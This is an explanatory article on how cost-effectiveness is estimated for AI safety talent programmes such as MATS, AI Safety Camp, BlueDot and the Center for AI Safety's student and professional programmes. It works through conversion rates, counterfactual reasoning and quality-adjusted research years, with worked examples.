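# Cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety talent programmes and the measurement of research impact

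## What talent programmes are and what an estimate must establish

An AI safety talent programme is a funded activity meant to bring people into AI safety research or make them better at it. This research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and it covers both technical questions, such as how to tell whether a model is deceiving its users, and policy questions. The programmes range from an evening at a conference to a year of paid research under a mentor. Funders could instead pay working researchers directly, so they want to know what they get for their money. A cost-effectiveness estimate is an attempt to quantify this as the benefit a programme caused divided by its cost.

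Funders use cost-effectiveness estimates to choose between grants, and organisers use them to choose which programmes to run. Applicants face a similar choice on a smaller scale, since they must decide whether to spend hours on applications that will probably fail. The main public set of estimates dates from 2023, when the Center for AI Safety commissioned models to help it prioritise among field-building programmes. It also hoped that explicit numbers would help organisations see exactly where they disagreed, and it called the models "a starting point for discussion, not a final verdict".

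### Kinds of programme

Many people first learn about AI safety in an introductory course. BlueDot Impact runs the best-known ones, which are online and open to people with no background in the field. It has trained over 7,000 people since 2022, according to Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site and so a weak source.

In a part-time camp, people join a research project while keeping their job or degree. AI Safety Camp has run such camps since 2018 on somewhere between $60,000 and $300,000 a year. SPAR, which pairs part-time mentees with experienced researchers, is much bigger. Kairos (2026), the non-profit that runs SPAR, reports 6,000 applications for the latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and says it expected to accept well over 500 people.

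A full-time mentored fellowship lasts a few months. MATS, a fellowship based in Berkeley and London, has 120 fellows and 100 mentors in its largest cohort so far, according to its *Summer 2026*. Fellows work 40 hours a week for 10 to 12 weeks, and those who do well can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. Most fellowships are much smaller. Pivotal, for example, has 129 alumni from seven cohorts, or about 18 per cohort.

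Student groups recruit earlier, at universities. Kairos supports them through its Pathfinder Fellowship, which grew from 15 student organisers a semester to over 100. According to an earlier Kairos job advert, the network had nearly 100 groups and more than $1.4 million in grants had been paid out.

The most useful costings for stipends, prizes and conference events come from the Center for AI Safety and are three years old. A round of undergraduate research stipends cost $50,000. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize contest to find backdoors hidden in neural networks, cost $65,000. A social at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, cost $5,200, and a workshop there cost $110,000, including $75,000 in award money that a cheaper version could have left out.

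"Participant" means something different in each of these. A MATS participant works 480 hours over twelve weeks, while a guest at the social may have stayed for two hours, so cost per participant is close to useless for comparing them. People also move from one programme to another. In April 2026, Kairos and the Berkeley research centre Constellation described the usual route as BlueDot, then ARENA (a technical bootcamp), then SPAR, then MATS, then a junior research post. Someone who completes this route appears on four lists of alumni, and if each programme claims the whole of that person's career, the field will count one researcher four times.

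### Push and pull

Most of these programmes are "push" programmes, which train people or get them interested in the field and rely on somebody else to employ them afterwards. "Pull" programmes fund posts so that people who can already do the research are paid to do it.

The Center for AI Safety used a hypothetical grant, a pure case of pull, as its baseline for comparison. The grant pays a talented research scientist for one year, or a PhD student for five, to work on anomaly detection (detecting inputs unlike those a system was trained on). A training programme that produces less research per dollar than this grant is hard to justify on research grounds, because the funder could have paid the researcher instead.

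Real programmes often mix the two. For winter 2027, MATS offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of computing and free housing. Fellows do research during the programme, so some of the benefit arrives even if they leave the field afterwards. A prize contest may train hardly anyone and still draw working researchers to a topic they would otherwise have ignored.

The distinction matters because push and pull can run short at different times. A trained person with no post adds little, and a funded post with no suitable candidate stays empty or takes someone from another safety team. Evidence on the present balance is thin. Kairos and Constellation say that many organisations find dozens of qualified applicants for a research post, but between none and five for a non-research post, even when hundreds apply. If that is right, push has exceeded pull for researchers, at least at junior level.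 But their claim rests on their own experience and anecdotes from their networks, and they made it while announcing a new residency for generalists (people who run programmes and organisations), so some caution seems fair.

### Present scale

AI safety talent programmes have received at least $70 million so far. The total is probably well above that, since BlueDot has raised $35 million and Kairos reports $50 million over two years from the foundation Coefficient Giving. The Kairos grant is much larger than an earlier one from the same foundation. *Kairos Project AI Safety University Group Support*, published under the foundation's former name, Open Philanthropy, records a grant of $886,285 for advising, workshops and mentorship for student groups. Kairos had three staff in January 2026 and twelve by the time it announced the $50 million.

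Places remain scarce. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, made about 120 offers and put about 63 people on a waiting list, according to an unsigned analysis that appears to be its own (MATS, 2026). Roughly one applicant in eighteen therefore received an offer. SPAR's figures imply a rate above one in twelve, and Pivotal typically accepts around 3%. Capacity is growing, however. MATS added its first autumn cohort this year as part of a move to three cohorts a year (MATS, 2026).

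Current estimates are that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows across the field will finish research programmes in 2026. The range dates back at least to April, when Kairos and Constellation gave it as the total for about 20 research fellowships, without a breakdown by programme. They also estimated that there are roughly seven non-research fellowships, with around 300 fellows in total.

If the larger number includes SPAR, which Kairos calls a research fellowship, then part-time mentees make up a good share of it. Some people also complete more than one programme, so 2,000 completed fellowships represent fewer than 2,000 new people. Even with a generous allowance for both, the intake is very large for a field that, according to the same announcement, currently has a few thousand researchers. The number of jobs would have to grow quickly to absorb that many people each year, so the number of people trained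 is a poor guide to how much research is gained.

### From money to lower risk

Funders ultimately want to lower the risk of harm from AI. An estimate has to connect a grant to that outcome through participants, additional researchers and additional research, and it can go wrong at each step.

An estimate must include everything that goes into a place on a programme. On the winter 2027 terms, the stipend and computing at MATS come to $43,200 per fellow, so a cohort of 120 would need about $5.2 million before housing, food, travel and staff. MATS does not pay its mentors, and no budget shows the research time they give up to work with fellows. Costs and results must also come from the same programme and the same years. Kairos found around 80 people who had taken full-time roles at core AI safety organisations after its programmes. They came through earlier rounds, whereas the $50 million pays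 for the next two years, so dividing one by the other to get $625,000 per person would be meaningless.

An estimate must also establish how many participants would have become researchers anyway. MATS says that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in the field. That figure includes people who were already heading into the field before they applied, and a fellowship that admits one applicant in eighteen presumably selects many of them. Programmes have mostly tried to estimate this by asking their own alumni, without a comparison group.

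A programme may add a researcher without adding research, because the newcomer might take a post that an equally good person would have filled, or might find nobody to learn from. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that organisations lack senior researchers to supervise juniors, which makes them extremely selective. An estimate must also account for how soon participants have an impact. Kairos now thinks its most promising participants start to have an impact within 5 to 9 months, rather than the one to three years it used to assume, but this is its own reading of a small, hand-picked group. Finally, an estimate must value the research itself. The Center for AI Safety devised a unit for this, the quality-adjusted research year, which weights each year of work by who does it and on what.

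The step from research to lower risk is the least certain, and the Center for AI Safety chose to leave it out of its estimate. It reasoned that estimating risk reduction requires strong assumptions about how research changes the outcome, whereas evidence can inform estimates of how many researchers a programme reaches and which topics they take up, and organisers can act on those sooner. This choice is sensible, but an estimate that ends in research can only compare research programmes with each other. It can't help anyone choose between a fellowship and a lobbying campaign. The Center for AI Safety acknowledged that its unit places no value on the work of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders. By the same logic, it would place no value on the work of most of the roughly 300 people in this year's non-research fellowships, even though Kairos and Constellation think the field now lacks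 generalists most.

A typical estimate multiplies these links together, so overstating the share of additional researchers by a factor of three overstates the final answer by the same factor, however careful the rest of the work is.

### Basic terms

A hypothetical camp can illustrate most of the terms. It costs $200,000 and takes 40 people, 10 of whom become AI safety researchers.

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the programme. If 10 of a camp's 40 participants become researchers, but 6 of them would have done so anyway, the camp caused 4 new researchers. The ordinary conversion rate counts all 10 and is 25%. A cost-effectiveness estimate needs the counterfactual conversion rate, which counts only the 4 and is 10%. Below, "conversion rate" means the counterfactual rate.

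Cost-effectiveness is the benefit caused divided by the cost, usually expressed per $1 million. If each of the 4 does five years of research that would not otherwise have happened, the camp produced 20 research years for $200,000, or 100 per $1 million. If the organisers had claimed credit for all 10 people, they would have reported 250. In a real example from Holton, who has proposed a similar measure, each new researcher costs $30,000 and does 10 quality-adjusted years of research, so $1 million buys about 333 years. He adds that the 10-year figure depends heavily on how soon advanced AI arrives, and using 5 years instead halves the result.

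A multiplier scales the value of an hour of research up or down, for example by the researcher's ability or by topic. A funder who thinks the camp's topic is worth three times the standard one would raise the camp's result from 100 to 300, with no additional people or hours of work.

Expected value is the average over possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A camp with a one-in-ten chance of producing 200 research years, and otherwise none, has an expected value of 20 research years, the same as a camp certain to produce 20. Applicants can use the same calculation to decide whether to apply, and *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* offers a calculator in which they set the value of their own time. If a place is worth £10,000 to someone (an invented figure), a 3.5% chance of it is worth £350. Applying is worthwhile if the form takes five hours and they value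 their time at £50 an hour, because the cost is then £250. It isn't worthwhile if they dislike applications enough to value that time at £200 an hour, which raises the cost to £1,000.

The Center for AI Safety's estimates range from 4.7 quality-adjusted research years per $1 million, for a $9 million programme called Atlas, to 29,000, for a $5,200 conference social. That is a gap of nearly four orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

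## Cost per new researcher

The simplest estimate stops as soon as a person has joined the field. It divides a programme's cost by the number of people who became AI safety researchers because of it:

Cost per new researcher = cost ÷ (participants × conversion rate)

The hypothetical camp described above spent $200,000 on 40 people and had a conversion rate of 10%, so each new researcher cost $50,000. Organisers can look up the total cost and the number of participants, but they have to estimate the conversion rate, and halving that rate doubles the cost per new researcher.

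Holton and Yagudin (2024) applied this formula to AI Safety Camp for Arb Research, a consultancy. Their main estimate in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* is $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher.

The assessment discloses a conflict of interest. The camp's organisers commissioned it and paid Arb $10,000, and Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are camp alumni with friends in its community. According to the disclosure, Holton investigated independently, but both directors and the organisers could comment before publication. Leech is also one of only four or five survey respondents who credited the camp with their move into the field, and the assessment uses him as the typical example.

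Holton and Yagudin chose to count new researchers because of a simple model from growth economics, which treats a field's productivity as the product of four factors: the number of researchers, how hard they work, how productive they are and how well the field matches them to projects. The last three have limits (there are only so many hours in a day, for example), whereas the number of researchers can keep growing. This is a good reason to expect headcount to matter most in the long run, but it is a weaker guide to this year's grants, because a 10% rise in any of the four factors raises the field's productivity by 10%.

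### Who counts as converted

The assessors surveyed participants from every camp and received replies from 24 of the 249 people who had taken part, or about 10%. People with strong feelings about a programme are more likely to answer a survey about it, so the assessors also traced the careers of 101 participants in camps 4 to 6, whether or not they had replied. Enough time had passed since those camps to see participants' later careers, and all three ran online, which made them easier to treat as one programme.

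The tracing began with a mechanical test that counted people as new researchers if they had no publications before the camp and at least one afterwards, excluding their camp project and its follow-on work. Of 101 people, 21 (20.8%) passed. The test is generous because the publication could be about AI in general and many of these people may already have been heading for research.

Holton and Yagudin then excluded those of the 21 who had earlier research experience in AI or a related field. That left 8 of 101 (7.9%) who had plausibly changed career direction after attending. This figure depends on a reading of 21 career histories and could be too low or too high. It excludes any experienced machine-learning researcher who would never have worked on safety without the camp, and it includes any novice who would have entered the field anyway. A comparison group could help resolve this, but the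 assessment had none.

Of the 24 survey respondents, 17 (71%) were working in AI safety or had a side project in it, but 4 (16.7%) called the camp pivotal to their starting alignment research. Another 8 said the camp had nudged them in that direction but that they were already on their way. A later passage gives the number who called it pivotal as five, without explaining the difference. The ordinary and counterfactual rates can therefore be far apart.

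If all 225 people who did not reply count as unconverted, the survey gives a rate of 4 in 249, or 1.6%. This is almost certainly too low, because the tracing found 8 plausible cases in three camps alone. If those cases are accepted, the rate across all camps is at least 3.2%, even if nobody else was converted. Holton preferred the 7.9% estimate and widened it to a range of 5–10%, in which he had 70% confidence.

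### From conversion rate to cost

Holton and Yagudin took their costs from the organisers' proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 a year. They assumed 100 participants a year, since participation had grown from 32 in camp 4 to 130 in camp 9, not counting research leads. The table applies those figures to each rival conversion rate.

| Conversion rate | Basis | Cost per new researcher on a $60,000 budget | Cost per new researcher on a $300,000 budget |
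|---|---|---|---|
| 20.8% | 21 of 101 traced participants | $2,900 | $14,400 |
| 16.7% | 4 of 24 survey replies | $3,600 | $18,000 |
| 10% | Top of the chosen range | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 5% | Bottom of the chosen range | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 1.6% | 4 of 249, with non-respondents unconverted | $37,000 | $187,000 |

The assessment published the four costs in the 10% and 5% rows. It labelled $6,000 optimistic and $60,000 pessimistic, and used the middle two, $12,000 and $30,000, as its headline range. The $12,000 figure combines the small budget with the low conversion rate, and the $30,000 figure the large budget with the high rate. That pairing makes sense if a better-funded camp converts more of its participants, but the assessment offers no evidence that it does. Without that assumption, the range is $6,000 to $60,000, which widens the ratio of highest to lowest cost from 2.5 to 10.

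The conversion rate is also uncertain because the sample is small. With 8 conversions among 101 people, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to about 15%. The cost per new researcher then ranges from $4,000 (15% conversion on the small budget) to $75,000 (4% conversion on the large budget). The interval covers only sampling error and doesn't account for mistakes in judging who had changed direction.

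The cost and conversion figures also come from different camps. The traced camps had about 34 participants each, while the budgets were proposals for a programme that would take 100 people a year. Jan Kulveit, commenting on the assessment, objected that the camps differed too much in format, leadership and participants to be evaluated together. Holton replied that he trusted the tracing data more for this reason, as the early camps met in person and probably attracted people who were already more committed. Leech agreed that the main estimates used only the online camps and added that they probably don't generalise. If a camp triples in size by accepting weaker applicants, its conversion rate may well fall, though it could rise if the new participants know less about the field and so have more room to change.

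### Comparison with direct grants

Holton and Yagudin compared the camp's cost of $12,000 or $30,000 per new researcher with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which had supported many individual researchers. From the fund's grants database, they calculated that upskilling grants, which pay people while they learn the work, averaged $53,000 for a year, and that funding a researcher cost $80,000 a year. Even assuming, in the fund's favour, that every upskilling grant creates a researcher who would not otherwise have joined the field, they concluded that the camp produced researchers at a similar or lower cost. The fund has since announced its closure, so both grant figures are best read as costs from 2024 or earlier.

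The assumption favours the fund, but the comparison favours the camp by leaving out most participants' living costs. An upskilling grant supports someone for a year of learning, while the camp runs a part-time project and leaves most participants to support themselves. One former participant, commenting on Holton and Yagudin, described leaving a job and then spending four months on learning and the camp project. At the fund's rate, four months of support would have cost nearly $18,000, more than the low end of the camp's headline cost.

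The assessment also compared $80,000 for a year of an existing researcher's time with about $40,000 to create a new researcher. It does not explain why the $40,000 is above the headline range. The comparison depends mostly on who pays the new researcher afterwards. A funder with $200,000 could buy two and a half years of work from existing researchers, or create one new researcher and pay that person for two years. The second option is worse unless the new researcher's work is at least 25% better. But if universities or companies pay the salaries, the funder can create five new researchers with the same money and get their later research for "free", as the assessment puts it.

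It is free only to that funder, and it adds research only if the employer would not otherwise have hired someone just as good. Holton tentatively guessed that creating researchers was the better use of money, partly because newcomers can attract support from outside the field. The assessment notes that more researchers will not advance the field if money is the limiting factor, and that the many open questions nobody is working on could reflect a shortage of either researchers or money.

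A reader of the assessment pointed out, and Holton agreed, that when the same funder pays for a newcomer's project, it drops the weakest project it would otherwise have funded. Suppose a funder can afford six projects and a new researcher proposes the best one yet. The funder drops the weakest of the original six, so the gain is the difference in value between that project and the newcomer's. A strong newcomer can therefore add a lot even when money is short, while one whose project is only slightly better than the one it replaces adds almost nothing.

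### Programmes that depend on each other

Ryan Kidd of MATS raised a more basic objection in reply to Holton and Yagudin. He called comparing an $80,000 researcher with a $40,000 newcomer a false equivalence if a funder cannot have one without the other. For example, the participant who spent four months on the camp went on to two rounds of MATS and then about a year of funded research. Such programmes are complements, so each is worth more when the others exist.

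Programmes understate the cost of a new researcher when each counts the same person but only its own spending. Suppose a camp spends $20,000 for each person it prepares for a fellowship, and the fellowship spends $50,000 to turn that person into a working researcher. If both stages are necessary, the researcher cost $70,000, but the camp will report $20,000 per new researcher and the fellowship $50,000. If a funder then moves money from the fellowship to the camp because the camp looks cheaper, the camp will prepare more candidates, but fewer people will become researchers.

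Kidd suggested judging each programme by how well it achieves its own purpose, taking into account the money and mentors' time it uses, and giving more money to whichever stage holds back the next. He thought the tightest constraint in January 2024 was training and mentorship, and that MATS's whole budget would have had substantially less impact if it had gone to the Long-Term Future Fund for independent researchers. As the head of a mentoring programme, he had an interest in that conclusion, though Linda Linsefors, one of the camp's organisers, agreed with him about MATS.

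Holton largely accepted the objection. He saw MATS as a next step after the camp for many participants, and agreed that their costs per researcher couldn't be cleanly compared because the programmes were "complements rather than substitutes". The assessment had already included a short warning about this. He hoped to model how a funder should divide money between the stages. That seems the right response, but the model would need more than each programme's cost per new researcher. It would also need estimates of how many more researchers are produced when one stage grows and the others stay the same size.

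Linsefors rejected the idea of stages altogether. She said that careers are not linear and that the camp takes people at very different points, including some who return to help on another project after leading their own. The camp accepts many less experienced research leads, whereas MATS is organised around a small number of well-known mentors. If she is right, even Kidd's advice is hard to follow, because a funder cannot assign the camp to a stage.

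### Bootcamps and courses

Later figures from other programmes have the same problem with the conversion rate. BlueDot analysed the careers of 342 alumni of its 2022 course and found that 123 (36%) were working roughly full-time on AI safety, up from 18 at the start. Of the 105 who had moved into the field, 20 had expressed no interest in an AI safety career when they applied. BlueDot compared their earlier plans with their later careers, read their survey answers, and concluded that most of the 20 would not be in the field without the course. The other 85 already wanted to work in AI safety, and BlueDot credits the course with getting them into useful roles sooner.

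Counting all 105 gives a rate of 31%, and counting only the 20 gives 5.8%. If a place on the course had cost $1,000 (an invented figure), each new researcher would have cost about $3,300 at the first rate and $17,000 at the second. The lower rate seems closer to a true conversion rate. It could be too low, since some of the 85 might never have found a job in the field on their own, or too high, since BlueDot vouches for only most of the 20. It falls within the 5–10% range for AI Safety Camp, but this may be a coincidence, because BlueDot sorted people by expressed interest and required full-time work, while Arb sorted them by research experience and required one publication.

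ML4Good runs in-person bootcamps. Carolina Oliveira, then at ML4Good, told Gergő Gaspar in an interview that its founder had tried hackathons, online courses, talks and a bootcamp, and that the bootcamp was the most cost-effective way to get people to commit to AI safety full-time. This is the organisation's assessment of its own programme. A bootcamp costs about €30,000 on average, mostly for staff, and takes around 20 people, so a place costs about €1,500. If ML4Good converted participants at the rate Arb estimated for AI Safety Camp, each new researcher would cost €15,000 to €30,000.

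Grant records give a rough check on those costs. Good Ventures, a foundation, lists a two-year grant to ML4Good of £709,496, or about $955,000. ML4Good runs around 12 bootcamps a year, so if the grant paid for all of them and nothing else, each would cost nearly $40,000, somewhat more than €30,000.

In 2026 ML4Good published an impact assessment that it had previously used in a funding application. The assessment reports a fully loaded cost per outcome, which includes overheads as well as the direct cost of running an event. ML4Good chose its outcome measures before surveying alumni, published the response rate and tried to account for people who had not replied. This is better than dividing a budget by the number of success stories. The assessment had no comparison group, although ML4Good says it aims to include one for its next cohort. Its cost per outcome is comparable with another programme's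 only if both define "outcome" in a similar way, because a change of career plan is easier to produce than a new researcher.

### What the measure leaves out

A cost per new researcher counts all new researchers equally, but a programme that produces researchers at half the price has no advantage if their work is worth half as much. Leech, who was doing a PhD at the time of the assessment, counts the same as Lucius Bushnaq, who was a research scientist at the safety organisation Apollo Research. The assessors thought Bushnaq the most impactful of the respondents who called the camp pivotal. Holton and Yagudin avoided judging the quality of research because they thought it too difficult, but said that doing so could change their conclusion.

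The measure doesn't distinguish between research topics either. The camp's better-known outputs include a paper on AI governance and one on detecting corrupted rewards in reinforcement learning, and a funder who cares about only one of these areas would want to count only the people who went into it. The assessment also assumes that more AI safety research is good. It notes that this would be false if the research were ineffective or added to the risk from AI.

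A count of new researchers doesn't show when they start doing research. Kidd said that much of MATS's impact comes from helping people become competent researchers sooner, when they might have entered the field anyway. A fellowship that brings someone in two years early produces two years of extra research, but that person doesn't count as a new researcher. A student who needs five more years of training, however, counts as a full new researcher today. Adjusting for delay and for the kind of job people take can change an estimate severalfold. When Holton did this, his conversion of the camp's figure into quality-adjusted research years fell from 333 to about 75 per $1 million.

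Some of the omissions make a programme look worse than it is. The camp's participants produced papers during and after their projects, and the median survey respondent had since been in touch with five people they met there. Leech said the camp mainly gave him the encouragement to think of himself as someone who could do this work. Kidd added that both programmes help people learn to lead research, which is valuable if good research leads are scarce. Holton replied that the assessment had treated effects it could not measure as negligible, to keep the estimate conservative.

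The assessment did not treat costs in the same way. It lists about $600,000 in outside grants to the camp's follow-on projects as an achievement. The grants were an achievement for the camp, but the money came from other funders, who could have spent it on something else.

Participants' unpaid time is probably the largest missing cost. At a conversion rate of 5–10%, the camp needs 10 to 20 participants to produce one new researcher. If each participant spends 100 hours on the camp (again an invented figure), that is 1,000 to 2,000 hours per new researcher, or roughly six months to a year of full-time work. At $25 an hour, this time would be worth $25,000 to $50,000, on top of what the camp itself spends.

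## Quality-adjusted research years

In July 2023, the Center for AI Safety published models of four programmes for students and three for working researchers. The models account for differences between researchers that a headcount leaves out, and express each programme's benefit in a single unit, the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). The code is public, so anyone can change a weight and rerun the estimate.

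### Definition and formula

One QARY is a year of research, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, by a research scientist of average ability for the machine-learning research community. The definition also assumes that the scientist is at peak productivity, does the work now rather than later, and stays in the AI profession, and that the topic is as relevant to AI safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make models withstand inputs designed to fool them.

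Work that departs from this standard counts for more or less than one QARY. The modellers set each weight by asking what trade they would accept. If they would swap one hour of a professor's time for ten hours of an otherwise similar scientist's, a professor has a scientist-equivalence of 10. They define ability and relevance in the same way. These weights are value judgements that evidence can inform but a survey of participants cannot determine.

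The formula for one participant's career is:

QARYs per participant = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (research labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × probability of staying in AI) dt

The integral adds up a person's research over the 60 years after the programme starts. Scientist-equivalence and ability are outside the integral because the modellers treat them as constant over time, although in practice they value PhD students at different rates before and after graduation.

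| Factor | Equals 1 for | Examples of other values |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist-equivalence | A research scientist | 10 for a professor, 0.1 for an engineer or PhD student |
| Ability | The average machine-learning researcher | 1.5 for PhD students in a top student group |
| Research labour | 2,000 hours of research a year | 0 for a student who has not started research |
| Relevance | Adversarial robustness | 10 for work on hidden backdoors, 0 for topics with little bearing on safety |
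| Productivity | Someone at their career peak | About 0.5 midway through a PhD |
| Time discount | Research done today | 0.8 for research done a year from now |
| Probability of staying in AI | Someone certain to stay | Falls over the course of a career |

QARYs are the product of these factors, so if any factor is zero, the total is zero. For example, a brilliant professor whose topic has a relevance of 0 produces no QARYs.

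The modellers run the calculation twice for each participant, once with the programme and once without it, and take the difference as the benefit. They then sum the benefits across participants and divide by the programme's cost in millions of dollars.

Quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) capture more of a programme's benefits than the conversion rate does. A programme can gain QARYs by turning a student into a scientist or by moving an existing scientist to a more relevant topic.

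### A worked example

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* introduces the formula with an invented programme that spends $200,000 on 10 undergraduates. Each student graduates two years from now and then does research for 58 years, until year 60. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, which gives a scientist-equivalence of 0.02. With the programme, they work on adversarial robustness, which has a relevance of 1, instead of something with a relevance of 0. Every other factor is 1.

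- With the programme: 0.02 × 58 × 1 = 1.16 QARYs per student
- Without it: 0.02 × 58 × 0 = 0
- Benefit: 10 × 1.16 = 11.6 QARYs
- Cost-effectiveness: 11.6 ÷ 0.2 = 58 QARYs per $1 million

(The match between 58 years and 58 QARYs is an accident of the numbers.)

In this example, each student has a 2% chance of becoming a scientist with or without the programme, so the whole benefit comes from the change of topic. The 11.6 QARYs is an expected value, which the actual result will almost never match. If the students' chances are independent, there is an 82% probability that none of the ten becomes a scientist and the $200,000 buys no research. If exactly one does, the money buys 58 QARYs.

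The companion evaluation, *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023), starts from a similar example in which a $100,000 programme gives each of 100 research scientists a 1% chance of switching to adversarial robustness for the next 60 years. The programme produces an expected 0.6 QARYs per person, or 60 in total. This equals 600 QARYs per $1 million, about ten times the student figure, because the programme spends $1,000 per person instead of $20,000, although each person's chance of success is half as large.

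### Four student programmes

The student evaluation covers very different kinds of programme. Atlas was a 10-day in-person programme for selected high-school students that came with a scholarship. MLSS was the Center for AI Safety's own summer course in machine-learning safety for undergraduates. "Student Group" is a composite of several expensive, high-engagement groups at top universities. "Undergraduate Stipends" refers to a scholarship that paid undergraduates who had found a research opportunity in machine-learning safety.

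The modellers started with the worked example's assumptions and replaced them in stages. The table gives the QARYs per $1 million after each stage.

| Programme | Real costs and participant numbers | Adding career paths and roles | Adding ability and relevance | Adding productivity, staying in AI and time discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 15 | 39 | 340 | 4.7 |
| MLSS | 190 | 270 | 1,000 | 19 |
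| Student Group | 520 | 470 | 2,800 | 140 |
| Undergraduate Stipends | 560 | 2,600 | 18,000 | 340 |

At the first stage every participant is still worth 1.16 QARYs, so the results differ only because the cost per participant differs. The published benefits imply that Atlas's $9 million paid for about 110 people, or roughly $80,000 each. MLSS cost about $6,000 per person, and the student group and the stipends each cost a little over $2,000 per person. The student group's count includes only that year's new students, who are about a third of those who take a meaningful part.

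The second stage replaces the flat 2% chance with a career path. A student must first pursue technical safety work seriously, for example by getting a research internship. They may then enter a top PhD programme, and may get a post at a strong research institution with or without the PhD. The model weights a scientist at 1, a professor at 10 and an engineer at 0.1. The modellers expect a PhD graduate to be worth about 0.67 scientists on average. Much of that could come from a small chance of becoming a professor, since a 5% chance would contribute 0.5.

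Undergraduate Stipends gains most from this stage, rising from 560 to 2,600. Each stipend holder now counts as about 0.09 of a scientist, equivalent to one in seven becoming a PhD graduate because of roughly $2,000. That is a strong claim for such a small payment. It would be more believable if the stipends went to students already close to a research career, but many of them would have got there without the money.

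Ability makes little difference at the third stage. The modellers put the average at 1.1 for Atlas participants, 0.9 for MLSS participants, 1 for the stipend holders and the student group's undergraduates, and 1.5 for the group's PhD students. This stage multiplies the result by almost nine for Atlas and by seven for the stipends. Nearly all of that increase comes from relevance, because the modellers expect participants to move to topics that the modellers value far above adversarial robustness. They think some students will move away from these topics after their PhD. The result for MLSS increases least, by a factor of just under four, because the modellers expect the programme to change its participants' later topics only slightly.

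The last stage, discounting for time, removes most of these gains. Participants do most of their research many years later, and at a discount rate of 20% a year, a year of research done eight years from now is worth about a sixth of one done today. The discount alone would cut the invented programme from 58 to about 3 QARYs per $1 million. The estimates for MLSS and the stipends fall by a factor of about 50. The estimate for Atlas falls by a factor of about 70 because its participants are still at school, and the estimate for the student group falls by a factor of only 20 because some of its members are PhD students who will be doing research soon.

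Atlas ranks last only because of its high cost per participant. Dividing each programme's final benefit by its implied number of participants gives about 0.7 QARYs per stipend holder, 0.4 per Atlas participant, 0.3 per student group member and 0.1 per MLSS student. If Atlas had cost as little per person as the student group, it would have been slightly more cost-effective than the group.

Atlas also has the weakest inputs of the programmes modelled. Its key organisers were too busy to discuss them, and the modellers compensated with optimistic assumptions, such as much better prospects for Atlas participants without a PhD than for their counterparts in other programmes. The unit does not count Atlas's aims beyond technical safety research. Atlas was also about to cut its stipends.

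### How one year of work comes to 84 QARYs

The baseline grants cost $500,000 for one year of the scientist's work and $250,000 for five years of the PhD student's. The modellers estimate 84 QARYs for the scientist, or 170 per $1 million, and 8.7 for the student, or 35 per $1 million. Both evaluations list the topic as trojans (hidden backdoors in neural networks), but the introduction to the models calls it anomaly detection.

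The student evaluation estimates that one scientist does 84 quality-adjusted years of research in a single year. One reader wondered if the figure included people the scientist would go on to mentor, but it doesn't. The modellers assume that the scientist is ten times as able as the average researcher and works on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, instead of one with a relevance of 0. Multiplying the two factors gives 100. A year's discounting, which lowers the average value of the work to just under 0.9 of its present value, and productivity slightly below the career peak bring the total down to 84.

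For the PhD student, one of the modellers offered this rough sum:

100 × 0.5 (productivity) × 0.1 (scientist-equivalence) × 5 (years) × 0.5 (time discount) = 12.5

He or she added that correcting the rounding errors in it gives 8.4, close to the published 8.7. The correction is hard to reproduce. With a 20% discount, the discount factor averages about 0.6 over five years, which raises the product to 15. To bring it down to 8.7, productivity and any smaller factors would together have to average about 0.29 over the whole PhD, well below the 0.5 given for its midpoint. This is possible if first-year students produce very little.

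The fivefold difference in cost-effectiveness between the two grants comes from the PhD student's lower productivity and the discount on the later years of the PhD. The low weight on PhD students doesn't contribute, because a student counts for a tenth as much as a scientist but also costs a tenth as much per year.

The assumption of tenfold ability matters a great deal because no talent programme is given a similar one. The modellers compare it to assuming that the grant reliably selects unusually productive researchers. They doubt that anyone can predict such large differences among students who don't yet have a publication record. A funder choosing a working scientist has that record, so the assumption is more defensible there than for a PhD student.

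Another reader looked for the tenfold ability factor in the code, but found every ability variable set to 1 and got an average ability of 1 when printing it for each model. Without the factor, the scientist would produce 8.4 QARYs instead of 84, so it must enter the published figure somewhere. Public code was supposed to make the factor easy to change, but a funder who thinks it is too generous first needs to know where it is.

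### Programmes for working researchers

The professional evaluation covers the Trojan Detection Challenge and the social and workshop at NeurIPS. Participants are already researchers, so the programmes can only change what they work on. The modellers distinguish contenders, who enter a contest or submit a paper, from attendees, who come but do neither. For contests, the modellers find the number of contenders at which the prize money per contender is just enough to attract that many.

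The table again gives QARYs per $1 million after each stage.

| Programme | Cost per participant | Costs and participant numbers | Adding roles | Adding ability and relevance | Adding productivity, staying in AI and time discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $300 | 1,800 | 690 | 5,500 | 390 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $200 | 3,100 | 6,500 | 47,000 | 3,300 |
| NeurIPS social | $15 | 34,000 | 77,000 | 394,000 | 29,000 |

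The ranking of the three programmes depends largely on their costs. The social is 11 times as cost-effective as the workshop before the modellers apply any weights, and about 9 times after they apply them all. Participants' roles also matter, since the contest attracted many engineers, who count for 0.1 each, while the social and the workshop attracted professors, who count for 10. The final stage lowers all three estimates by a factor of about 14, a smaller reduction than for any student programme, because the participants are already doing research.

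The assumed effect on each person is small. The modellers think that before the contest, contenders other than engineers were equally likely to be working on relevant trojans research (relevance 10) or on something with a relevance of 0.1, an average of 5.05. Afterwards, 2% of their research shifts to trojans, which raises the average to 5.15. Engineers do not change topic. For the social, the assumed gain in relevance is about 0.05.

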